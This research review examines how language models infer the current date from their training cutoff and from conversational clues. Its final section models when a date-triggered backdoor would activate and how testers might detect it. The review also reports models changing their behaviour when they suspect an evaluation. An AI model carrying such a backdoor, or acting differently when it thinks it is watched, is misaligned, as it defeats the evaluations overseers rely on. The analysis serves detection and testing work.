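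- a low level *L* from month *B* onwards

The width of the edge is *B* − *S*. If the two are adjacent months, the model's knowledge ends almost at once, and if they are a year apart, its knowledge of that year is partial. The researchers repeat the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much *B* varies. The dates differ between models, as does how precisely the method can locate them.

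### Why the edge is blurred

One cause is that little has been written yet about recent events when the training data is collected, which may also explain why LLaMA2's answers lagged about three years behind its cutoff. As an invented example, suppose that a share 1 − e^(−*a*/6) of an event's eventual coverage exists after *a* months. The training data would then contain 15% of the eventual coverage for an event one month before the cutoff, 63% for one six months before, and 86% for one a year before. A model trained on this data would know less about each successive month of the year before the cutoff, even if its developer had collected every page on the web up to that date.

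Models can also correctly guess some events after their cutoff, which makes the cutoff look less sharp. A model that knows who was leading a league in December has a good chance of guessing who won it in January. Shankar gives both effects as reasons for the smooth curves in the quiz results and uses the midpoint of each curve as the estimated cutoff.

Old text in new collections is another cause. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found it with the perplexity method that van Adrichem and colleagues later compared with their tense test. They collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well models predicted each version. *Perplexity* expresses this as

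exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The measured cutoff is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity.

For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the lowest point was March 2020, the exact date of the collection's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama models it was mid-2019, even though their data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl from 2023 still picks up many copies of Wikipedia text that other sites made years earlier. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many that differ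 slightly, sometimes only in spacing.

The Pile's developers included their recent copy of Wikipedia three times, so it outweighed the older versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on the Pile with the duplicates removed, the sharp low point disappeared and the measured cutoff moved earlier.

This method finds the version of a page that is most common in a model's training data, which may be older than the latest information the model learned. A RedPajama model could have learned some facts from 2022 and still predict the 2019 version of a page best. This probably explains why the method did so much worse than the tense test on newer models.

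Developers also train models in stages, and the data for each stage can end at a different time. The year at which the OLMo2 models change verb tense moved later when the second stage began. Later stages are usually much smaller, so they can update a model's style or its sense of what year it is without teaching it much about recent events.

A model may keep a trace of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages on different sets of names. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including names that were not in the classifier's own training data. A model could in principle use this signal to judge how recent a fact is, but the signal reflects training order, and an article from 2015 may well appear in the last stage of training.

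Some forms of question can hide a drop in a model's performance after its cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two kinds of question about the same scientific papers. On multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers, the tested models did equally well on papers from before and after their cutoffs. Most did worse on the later papers when they had to fill in missing words from the original text, presumably because they had learned the wording of the older papers, which helped only if the question repeated it.

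### Recognising a text as new

A model finds text from after its cutoff harder to predict, which might help it recognize that text as new. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between 2016 and mid-2020. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at about that time.

Models trained only on historical text allow a stronger test, because centuries of later events are new to them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Events after a model's cutoff were harder to predict overall, but the difficulty began to rise around the cutoff, sometimes shortly before it.

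*Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a classical Chinese model with training text that ends in 1840. The test texts are histories that scholars compiled later, with an entry for each year, so the style stays fairly constant while the events change. Relative to modern models, entries for years after 1840 were about 38% harder for the historical model to predict than entries for years up to 1820. The same measure also rose by 9% to 20% for other models of older text, including some with training data that did not stop at 1840, so some of the increase came from changes in the language or subject matter rather than from the cutoff.

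Present-day web text also changes gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models do steadily worse, with no abrupt drop, as the gap between training text and test text widens. It also reports that they do worse on later text than on earlier text.

In all of these studies, researchers read the model's probabilities from outside. A chat model may not be able to use those probabilities itself, and an obscure old text can be as improbable as a new one, so the model's behaviour is better evidence of whether it can tell them apart. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models distinguish real citations from invented ones. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real papers as invented more often when the papers were from 2024 and 2025, which the study treats as later than most of the models' training data. The rates rose by 35 to 62 percentage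 points, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain because changing the prompt's wording alone could move the rate by 10 to 37 points. Still, the models evidently treated unfamiliarity with a paper as a sign that it didn't exist, when it could equally have meant that the paper was new.

Jia comes closest to testing whether models can date new material. The models received economic figures for one month, with the date and other identifying details removed, and had to date them. One model gave the right year for 11 of 16 months between February 2025 and June 2026. Nine months of that period fell before the model's measured cutoff, and it was right for 3 of the 8 months after. Always answering 2025 would have been right for 11 of the 17 months in the period and 2 of the last 8. The model may have had a default year and inferred little from the figures.

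### A classifier that never consults the model

*Membership inference* is the task of telling whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It looks like a good way to measure recognition, since text from after the cutoff cannot have been in the data. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia articles about events, counting those created before 2017 as training text and those created from 2023 onwards as new text. Methods that use a model's probabilities separate the two groups fairly well.

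Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoK* that separating the two groups of text proves very little about the model. They trained a simple classifier to do it by counting words, without a language model. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The word counter scored 0.99, whereas the method introduced with WikiMIA had scored 0.74 using a large Llama model. The most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023".

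*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found the same problem in all eight test sets it examined. On WikiMIA, a classifier based on word counts correctly identified 94.7% of the training texts while mislabelling 5% of the new texts as training texts. The best published method identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Checking only whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

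Narrowing the time gap reduces the clues but does not remove them. In one set, the training texts were scientific papers from February 2023 and the new texts were papers from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from a conference with a March deadline. Meeus and colleagues found even subtler differences in books from Project Gutenberg. All the books came from the same decades of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but the site had changed its standard notices between uploads.

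Researchers have to compare seen and unseen texts that are otherwise alike to measure whether a model recognizes the text itself. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* with the OLMo2 models, whose training data is public. They matched the two groups for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The word counter's AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance, so the obvious clues were gone. The best of 18 methods that used the language models reached only 0.68, and it scored even lower on text from the main training stage. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups again, scores moved by as much as 0.42.

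*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), also on OLMo2, reports that a few dozen long documents give good evidence of whether their whole collection was in the training data, while most single documents give only weak evidence of whether they were. A long conversation containing many new documents might therefore give a model a better chance of inferring that time has passed than one article would.

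Tests of knowledge have a similar weakness, because scores can drop for reasons other than a model's cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares scores on puzzles posted before and after May 1, 2026, and warns that a drop could mean either that the models had seen the older puzzles or that the newer ones are harder. Testing several models with different cutoffs on the same questions helps separate these explanations, because a change in difficulty should affect all the models at the same date.

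Words such as "2023" and "GPT-4" spoil membership tests, but they are legitimate evidence for date inference. The word-counting classifiers had an advantage over a language model in using this evidence, because their training included labelled examples from both sides of the dividing date. They could learn to associate "GPT-4" with March 2023 from the March papers, but a model with a cutoff in February 2023 would have had no such examples.

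## How models reason from their cutoff and surroundings to the present

A model can infer that the present is later than its cutoff even if it recognises nothing in the text as new, because developers take months to turn training data into a finished model and people keep using it long after its release.

### The average gap between cutoff and use

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page gives a training cutoff of January 2026, a release date of June 30, 2026, and a retirement date no sooner than June 30, 2027. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), has the same release date. Counting from the end of January, the delay before release, *d*, is five months. If people use the model evenly over a service life *L* of twelve months, the average request arrives

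*d* + *L*/2 = 5 + 6 = 11 months

after the cutoff, at the end of December 2026. The first requests arrive five months after the cutoff and the last ones seventeen months after it.

A model that assumed it was January 2026 would be 11 months early on average. If it always guessed the end of December, its average error would be *L*/4, or three months, the smallest possible for a fixed guess. To do better, the model needs a clue about how long it has been in service.

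Assuming steady use is a simplification, because customers move to newer models. Anthropic already offers Claude Sonnet 5.5. If use of Sonnet 5 halved every three months after its release, the average request in the first year would arrive about 8.5 months after the cutoff, and half would arrive within 7.7 months. If people instead used it steadily for two years, the average would be 17 months.

When use is uneven, the best guess depends on how errors are scored. The median date gives the smallest average error, and the mean date gives the smallest average squared error. In N8 Programs's short story *What's the date?* (2026), a chatbot weighs this choice after a user demands only a date. It recalls when its predecessors came out, allows four to six months between cutoff and release, and tries to work out which model it is. It also considers that the user may be simulated. This last point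 applies to real models too, because developers run many tests before release. A model that suspects such a test should guess an earlier date.

### Short and long delays

The delay between a model's cutoff and its release varies a lot. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* lists 20 models that were current in September 2026, ten of them with a published cutoff. For those ten, the delay ranged from less than two months to nearly thirteen, with a median of just under five. The table shows five of them and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

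| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Delay | Average gap over a year of even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 2 months | 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | April 5, 2025 | 7 months | 13 months |
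| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 13 months | 19 months |

No single rule will fit all of these models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro added Sonnet 5's 11 months to its own cutoff, it would estimate the date as the end of December 2025, seven weeks before Google released the model.

A model also has to start from the right cutoff, which it may have to infer from its own knowledge alone. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives the cutoff as May 2026, but Shankar's quizzes measured it at around the end of December 2025. The delay before release was nearly seven months if counted from the measured cutoff, instead of two.

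Shankar found that models' answers about today's date correlate with their measured cutoffs. This correlation doesn't show whether the models allow for the time between their cutoff and the present, because it would be the same whether they all gave their cutoff as the date or all added ten months to it.

There is some direct evidence that models take this step. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt. They named the right family but could not identify their version, or whether they were a Haiku or an Opus, for example. Variengien then let models search the web and run code to test their own abilities. This hardly changed their guesses about which model they were, and most of the change came from finding their cutoff and assuming they were released after it.

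Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and they concern a model's identity rather than the date, which a model with web access could look up. But a model that can reason "I was released after my cutoff" has most of what it needs to conclude that the present is also later than its cutoff, though it could still underestimate how much later. The recent models underestimated their own capabilities, and Variengien suggests that they base their picture of themselves largely on descriptions of earlier models in their training data. A model that mistakes itself for an earlier one will probably also assume that the present date is from that earlier model's time.

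### Clues in the surroundings

Products built on a model usually put a lot of text before the user's first message, such as instructions, lists of tools and details of the user's computer. Much of this text is newer than the model's training data. In May 2026, Steve Phelps asked models to treat their conversation as their only sample of the world after their cutoff, infer what they could from it, name the evidence for each claim and rate their confidence (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). He tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in their ordinary chat interfaces, and Opus 4.7 again in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

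The transcripts show which details models treat as evidence, but all four conversations included the date, May 9, 2026, so they can't be used to measure how accurately the models could have inferred it. Phelps also did not verify the models' statements about their hidden instructions.

Both copies of Opus 4.7 picked their own name as the most certain thing they could not have learned in training. This fits Variengien's finding that models without a system prompt don't know their version. A name gives only a rough lower bound on the present date, because a model that has never read about Opus 4.7 has to guess when it was released.

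Identifiers can be more precise. The chat copy saw "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" in a list of models and inferred that Claude Haiku 4.5 was released on or near October 1, 2025. Jozefiak gives October 15, two weeks later. The Claude Code copy read that the most recent Claude family was "4.X" and concluded that no Claude 5 model had been released yet. Clues like this, which limit how late the present date can be, are rare. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, so the line was either written before then or out of date. Only a reader who knows about Fable 5 can infer this, and Opus 4.7 could not.

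The Claude Code copy also noticed that the user's computer was running version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It recalled the version at its cutoff as roughly 6.13, and judged that reaching 7.0 by mid-2026 would fit the project's release pattern. It had only medium confidence because the number could have come from a customised kernel.

The kernel version could have dated the conversation quite well. Linux developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks, and recently they have moved to the next whole number after 19 or 20. Version 7.0 would then be seven releases after 6.13:

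7 × 9.5 weeks ≈ 67 weeks ≈ 15 months

Counting from version 6.13's release in January 2025 correctly puts 7.0 in the spring of 2026. But Opus 4.7 identified 6.13 as the version current at its cutoff, January 2026. Counting from that date would have put 7.0 in the spring of 2027, a year too late, whereas out-of-date knowledge usually makes a model guess too early.

Opus 4.7 drew almost entirely different inferences in the two settings. In the chat interface it relied on the wording of its instructions, while in Claude Code it relied on the tools and the computer. A model could therefore estimate different dates in two products on the same day.

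### When the evidence contradicts the assumed date

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an extreme case on X in November 2025. He had early access to Google's Gemini 3, which denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised that the web search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini 3 searched the web and accepted the date. He suspected that this early version had an out-of-date system prompt, which may have made the model more likely to dispute the date.

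Gemini 3's suspicion is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a 0.1% probability to the present being a year past its cutoff and a 1% probability to the user playing a trick. The user would produce convincing articles in either case, so the trick remains ten times as likely however many articles the user pastes in.

Search results are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control them. If a user trying to trick the model had only a 1% chance of faking them, one search would make the later date ten times as likely as a trick. A model that had accounted for the delay between its cutoff and release might have started with a 90% probability of being well past its cutoff, and the first article would have been enough for it to accept the later date.

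Training can also lead models to treat new material as fiction or error. The training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff may include many texts that describe 2027 as the present. All of them are novels, forecasts, jokes or mistakes, because 2027 had not arrived when they were written. The rule that texts set after the cutoff are not factual reports holds throughout the training data but becomes wrong soon after training ends.

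Suspicion that a situation is a test can have the same effect. In Phelps's transcripts, the chat copy of Opus 4.7 was told the date outright but said it might be in a test with a made-up date and product list. It said it would most like to check this against a current headline or a trustworthy clock. GPT-5.5 said it would most like to verify that it was GPT-5.5 and not part of a "prompt fiction or test harness".

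Models seem to be growing more suspicious that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. These audits were tests, so the suspicion was correct, and the figures don't show how often the models suspect real users of testing them. But a model that expects tests can explain any surprising date as part of one.

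Stated and implied dates can also conflict. Suppose a system prompt gives the date as May 9, 2026, and the user pastes in a report that names Andy Burnham as prime minister. Burnham took office in July, so either the prompt's date is outdated or the report is false. Only clues later than the stated date contradict it, since people often read old news.

A model's own knowledge can be a clue to the present date. If someone tells a model that the year is 2012, but the model can name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, the stated date must be false or hypothetical.

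### Experiments with false past dates

To test a model's forecasting, researchers often tell it that today is a past date and ask what will happen next. This saves them from waiting for the outcome, but the test works only if the model can set aside what it knows about later events.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, the models had to assume a date before a disaster, election result or other surprising event and then say exactly when the event happened. The researchers kept only events that a model could date correctly when asked normally, and counted a correct date as a *leak* of later knowledge. The table shows how often the models leaked when the assumed date was a week, a month or a year before the event. The first figure in each pair is for a prompt that only stated the assumed date, and the second is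 for a prompt that also told the model not to use later information.

| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% / 38.0% | 34.0% / 9.5% | 12.1% / 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% / 26.7% | 34.8% / 5.3% | 27.9% / 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% / 97.7% | 96.6% / 94.4% | 86.1% / 71.7% |

The explicit instruction helped GPT-4o and Claude a lot but hardly helped Gemini. However, when the researchers had Gemini review its first answer for later information and try again, its rate fell to 20.0% for the one-week gap and 3.8% for the one-year gap.

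All three models leaked more when the event was close to the false date. The researchers conclude that models can only roughly separate events before a date from events after it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found the same pattern in a later set of models, with average leak rates of 40.0% when the event was one day from the false date, 32.5% at 14 days and 27.9% at 30 days.

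The wording of the questions may have caused some of these leaks. Asking when an event "was" implies that it has already happened, but the stated date is before the event. A model that gives the real date may have followed the implied date over the stated one, which is defensible. The sample question in *ExAnte* is about when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, and it gives the present date as January 28, 2012, which is after the accident on January 13. If the test itself contains such errors, some of the counted leaks were legitimate answers.

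Questions about share prices avoid the first problem because they are openly about the future. Liu, Wei and colleagues gave the models a false date and asked for a company's share price exactly one year later. They counted a forecast as a leak if it differed from the real price by less than 3% of the price on the false date. With only the false date, GPT-4o leaked 87% of the time, Claude 87% and Gemini 36%. Telling the models not to use later information reduced these rates to 7%, 44% and 6%.

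GPT-4o improved in that it stopped giving the real price, but the average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491. It was still not forecasting as someone living in 2022 would have.

Open-ended tasks were harder to control. When the models had to list notable papers in a field from before a certain date, between 66% and 86% of the lists included at least one later paper, whether or not the prompt forbade later information. (If each list had five papers and the errors were independent, an 80% rate would mean that about one paper in four was too late.) When the models had to write five facts about a topic as of a past year, only 10% to 21% of the replies included later information, and forbidding it again made little difference. A model can list a paper it knows well without checking the date, but it rarely mentions GPT-4 in an account of 2021.

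*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) similarly found that telling a model its knowledge ended earlier worked fairly well for direct questions about later facts. It worked poorly when a later fact was causally related to the answer but not asked about directly.

A leak of that kind is hard to detect from one answer. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives an example in which the model Kimi K2 had to forecast US interest rates. The prompt gave the date as May 15, 2005, supplied the latest figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and forbade the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi K2 forecast a rise from 3% to 5% by May 15, 2006, on the grounds that the central bank usually raises rates by a quarter of a point at each of its eight meetings a year. The actual rate that day was 5%. The reasoning mentions nothing from after 2002, so a reader can't tell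 whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

Their solution is to ask the same question again with a different present date. The second prompt contains the same economic figures and the same ban on knowledge from after May 2002, but says that today is February 15, 2030, and asks for a forecast for a year after that. Nobody can remember interest rates from 2031. In symbols, they collect many forecasts of each kind,

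*y*₁ = M(today = *t*, target = *t* + *h*, limit = *t* − *d*)

*y*₂ = M(today = *t*′, target = *t*′ + *h*, limit = *t* − *d*)

where M is the model, *t* the original date, *t*′ the fake future date, *h* the one-year horizon, and *d* the three years between the original date and the limit on knowledge. A model that used only the permitted information should produce the same spread of forecasts for both dates. None of the models that they tested did.

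A difference between the two sets does not prove that a model remembered the real interest rate, because the model may associate 2030 with different rates than 2005, much as ChronoGPT seemed to associate dates with economic growth. In either case, the stated date changed the forecast even though the instructions said that only the figures should count.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used forecasting questions that had already been settled and found that models told to ignore what they knew did not perform like models that had never learned the outcome. Asking the first group to reason step by step did not solve the problem, even when the written reasoning contained no later facts.

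Training may work better than prompting. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports the fewest leaks in models fine-tuned to check a draft answer against the stated date, rather than to imitate correct answers. This resembles the self-checking that helped Gemini in *ExAnte*.

In all these experiments, as in Qian and colleagues' test of GPT-5, a stated date changed the answers the models would give much more than the knowledge they had, and it often failed to change even their verb tense. A model given a false date is therefore not in the same position as a model actually used on that date.

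## What the errors mean for backdoors keyed to an implied date

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) cites earlier experiments that trained date-triggered backdoors into models. If the date is only implied, the errors measured so far suggest that such a backdoor would activate too early in a few conversations, too late in many, and never in conversations without clues.

### Reading a date and inferring one

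A stated date is a short string that a model can copy. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, OLMo2-1B was tuned with a year in its system prompt. It then repeated a new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7% of cases.

The date is often in the prompt even when no developer typed it. A *chat template* is the code that turns a conversation into the single text a model receives. Zahran and colleagues found that the templates of many open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, insert a date, usually the current one, as does OpenAI's API. But the IBM and Mistral templates omit the date if the developer supplies a system prompt, and the Llama 3.1 template doesn't take the date from the system clock.

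Suppose a backdoor activates when a conversation's date line gives a date in 2027 or later, and that these date lines are correct. On January 1, 2027, the share of conversations that activate it would jump from about zero to the share that contain a date line.

However, models can have the date and still fail to use it. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether assistants notice when elapsed time affects the safety of a request. Models that had only the current time, or no time at all, caught 18.6% of the problems. Timestamps on every message doubled the catch rate compared with the current time alone, but models still worked out the elapsed time correctly and then failed to check whether it mattered. As far as the researchers know, widely used chat products don't attach such timestamps. These figures describe ordinary behaviour, and a backdoor trained to respond to the date might not have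 the same weakness.

Many conversations contain no clues to the date. "Make this sentence more polite" could come from any year. A study by OpenAI and Harvard gives a rough idea of how many conversations do contain clues. It found that people were seeking information in 24% of ChatGPT conversations, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* explains that this category covers searches about people, products and current events. The category only loosely matches conversations with clues, because a question about Napoleon contains no clue to the present, while a request to edit a pasted email may contain several. The study also covered only consumer accounts. A programming agent almost always has clues, since nearly every project it opens lists software versions.

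### A simple model of activation

Suppose that whenever a conversation has usable clues, the model's estimate of the present equals the true date plus a constant bias and a random error that follows a bell curve. The backdoor activates if the estimate has reached the intended date. Then

share activating = *c* × Φ((*t* − *T* + *b*) / *s*)

where *c* is the share of conversations with usable clues, *t* the true date, *T* the intended date, *b* the bias and *s* the spread (standard deviation) of the estimates. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so it is 50% at 0 and 2.3% at −2.

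For example, if *c* = 0.3, *b* = −1 year and *s* = 0.75 years, then six months before the intended date, *t* − *T* is −0.5 years. Adding the bias gives −1.5 years, and dividing by the spread gives −2. The normal cumulative probability at −2 is about 2.3%, and 30% of that is about 0.7%.

| True date | Estimates that have reached *T* | Share of all conversations activating | In 10,000 conversations |
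|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before *T* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 6 months before *T* | 2.3% | 0.7% | 68 |
| *T* | 9.1% | 3% | 274 |
| 6 months after *T* | 25% | 8% | 757 |
| 1 year after *T* | 50% | 15% | 1,500 |
| 2 years after *T* | 91% | 27% | 2,726 |

Nobody has measured these three quantities for present dates inferred from conversations, but the values are plausible. If Claude Sonnet 5 took its training cutoff for the present, it would be early by 11 months on average, which is close to the bias used here. The spread of 0.75 years is close to the 0.82 years by which estimates scattered in the verb tense test. Without the bias, that spread would put the estimate in the right calendar year about 47% of the time, compared with 55% for the best open model in Herel and colleagues' headline-dating test.

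Activation in this example has no clear starting date. The share takes 2.56 × *s*, or about 23 months, to rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Models' knowledge also ends gradually. *Lüshi-1840* describes the rise in a model's difficulty with later events as "a ramp, not a step". If a company released such a model on the intended date and retired it a year later, the share would never exceed 15%.

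The backdoor can activate in at most a fraction *c* of conversations, however accurate the model's date estimates become. For a programming agent that sees clues in every conversation, *c* is 1 and every figure in the table more than triples. The activation rate is then 2.3% six months before the intended date and 50% a year after it.

The formula also assumes a constant bias, so that the estimates advance as fast as the calendar. If a model relies partly on a default year, its estimates will fall further behind over time. Suppose it takes the average of the date the clues point to and a default of January 2026, and the intended date is January 2027. The backdoor would then not activate in half of the conversations with clues until January 2028, and the share that activate it would take almost four years instead of two to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its maximum.

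### False activations

In the example, an average of about 0.9% of conversations trigger a false activation over the year before the intended date. A service with a million conversations a year would have about 9,300 false activations in that year.

Each time the backdoor activates, someone could discover it, but only if they check the conversation and recognise the behaviour as abnormal. An openly hostile reply would probably attract a complaint, while a slightly worse answer could pass for an ordinary mistake.

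Texts about other periods can cause false activations much earlier than the bell curve predicts. Suppose one conversation in 200 concerns a novel, game or forecast set after the intended date, and the model mistakes the setting for the present in a tenth of them. That adds 50 false activations per 100,000 conversations, even years before the intended date. Two years before it, the bell curve alone gives only about 1 per 100,000. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake with the past when it answered that Barack Obama was still president in December.

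Old texts have the opposite effect. If a user pastes in a 2019 article in 2028, the model may estimate a date earlier than the intended one, so the backdoor stays inactive even though its condition is met. Conversations that mix old and new material would make the bias more negative and the spread wider.

Models can also place the present too late. In the verb tense test with months, OLMo2-7B switched tense at January 2029, five years too late. If a backdoor with the condition "2027 or later" relied on the same internal signal, it could activate from the model's first day of use.

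### How activation would spread across models

If several models had the same backdoor, for instance because their developers used the same contaminated data, they would not activate it at the same time, because their estimates of the present differ. In a single informal debate about the current year that Opper ran at the end of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for 2025, while Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 argued for 2024.

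Cutoffs differ by more than a year even among models in use at the same time. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and *Puzzling-Bench* gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models with these cutoffs and an intended date of January 1, 2027. It assumes that each model's estimates are early by the gap between its cutoff and that date, and that this error stays the same afterwards. The other values are unchanged.

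| Cutoff | Bias | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | Half of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | −23 months | 0.2% | 3% | 16% | December 2028 |
| January 2026 | −11 months | 3% | 16% | 28% | December 2027 |
| June 2026 | −6 months | 8% | 22% | 29% | July 2027 |

On the intended date, the newest model would activate the backdoor almost fifty times as often as the oldest. The dates on which the three models reached half of their maximum activation rate would span 17 months. An investigator who tested only the oldest model could easily conclude that there was no problem.

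For a group of models, the overall spread combines the scatter within each model and the differences between their biases:

*s*(total)² = *s*² + *s*(biases)²

The three biases have a standard deviation of about 0.59 years, which raises the overall spread from 0.75 to 0.96 years.

A single widely reported event could reduce the error in a model's inferred date. If the model learned before its cutoff when an event would take place, such as a scheduled election, a report of the result shows that the date has passed, and the model's default year matters less. A surprise, such as a resignation, helps less because a model with an older cutoff doesn't know when it happened.

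If such an event fell on the intended date, 2% of conversations mentioned it soon afterwards, and every model drew the right conclusion in 90% of those, each model's share would rise by about 1.8 percentage points within days. The newest model would activate the backdoor about five times as often as the oldest, instead of fifty times.

A sudden rise in the same unusual behaviour across several models would also be easier for monitors to notice than a slow one. It is uncertain whether models would draw the right conclusion. In the test with 29 named events, even mentioning the 2028 Olympics did not make the two OLMo2 models more likely to use future verbs.

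### Why the measured errors may understate the risk

Most of the errors come from prompting models not trained to infer the present date. Training can improve related skills considerably, as it did when small models learned to date news in *Time-R1* and old prose in Raihan and Zampieri's tests.

If training reduced both the bias and the spread to three months, the onset would be much sharper. Six months before the intended date, the share would be 4 in 10,000 instead of 68 in 10,000. It would be about 5% on the date and almost the full 30% a year later. Greater accuracy would make the backdoor more effective and remove most of the false activations that could expose it.

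But training can use only text that already exists. Feuerstein and colleagues tested how far a learned direction for time extends beyond its reference texts, using the average embedding of each day's world news articles from May 2020 to October 2025. Days between the reference days came out in roughly the right order, but earlier and later days did not, and accuracy fell as the gap from the reference days grew. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects changing topics rather than a universal scale of time. Training could therefore sharpen a boundary within the period it covers more reliably than one after the cutoff.

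Another objection is that a model can act on signs of a period without being able to name a date. The verb tense test recovers the cutoff from base models that give scattered answers about the current year. GPT-5 often chose the right financial figure even when it said it didn't know the answer. In preliminary tests by Feuerstein and colleagues, embeddings still carried information about time after the researchers had masked years, events and people's names. Asking a model what year it is therefore cannot rule out that its behaviour depends on the period.

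The objection doesn't show that unstated estimates are more accurate than stated ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues' two fact-based tests never asked for a year, yet the models' answers didn't consistently point to one. Both tests used small models, so larger ones may do better. Clues to the date are also weakest for backdoors with a recent threshold, because ordinary phrasing barely differs from one year to the next.

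Later models may be more accurate in general, and they already are on known history. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 batches of 6, 10 or 20 statements about US presidents and asked which were chronologically possible. It judged 91% to 99.8% of them correctly, depending on the batch. The gap between cutoff and release has also shrunk for some models, to about two months for Claude Opus 5. A shorter gap reduces the error when a model assumes that the present date is its cutoff date.

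A bias of −1 year and a spread of 0.75 years could well understate the accuracy of a model from late 2026. A model that is better at inferring dates would probably also notice more clues, which would raise *c*. However, unlike the presidents' terms, which were in GPT-4.1's training data, the present is not in any model's training data. Better inference also doesn't help when a conversation contains no clues to the date.

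### Testing for an implied date

A tester who changes only the date in the system prompt can miss a backdoor that relies on content, and ordinary test questions make this more likely. Zahran and colleagues used four common question sets, all published in 2021 or 2023, so the questions could not contain evidence that the year is 2027.

Moving the stated date backwards does not recreate an earlier present either, because models go on using later knowledge, as Liu and colleagues found with *ExAnte*. A test should therefore vary the period of the content separately from the date line. For a suspected threshold in 2027, the combinations might look like this:

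| Stated date | Activation when content implies 2026 | Activation when content implies 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A false activation or an unrelated fault | The trigger depends on content |
| 2028 | The trigger depends on the date line | Either is enough, or the trigger needs both |
| None | A false activation or a late default year | The trigger depends on content and may yield to a stated date |

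Testers rarely know the date that activates a backdoor, so they would need to try text that implies several different years. They should change one kind of clue at a time where possible, and include old documents and stories set in the future. Those stories could activate the backdoor well before the intended date.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the stated date and recording it with every result so that results can be reproduced. None of the 11 evaluation systems they examined fixes the date by default. But a single fixed date would keep every run on the same side of a backdoor's date threshold, so a search for backdoors needs a series of fixed dates.

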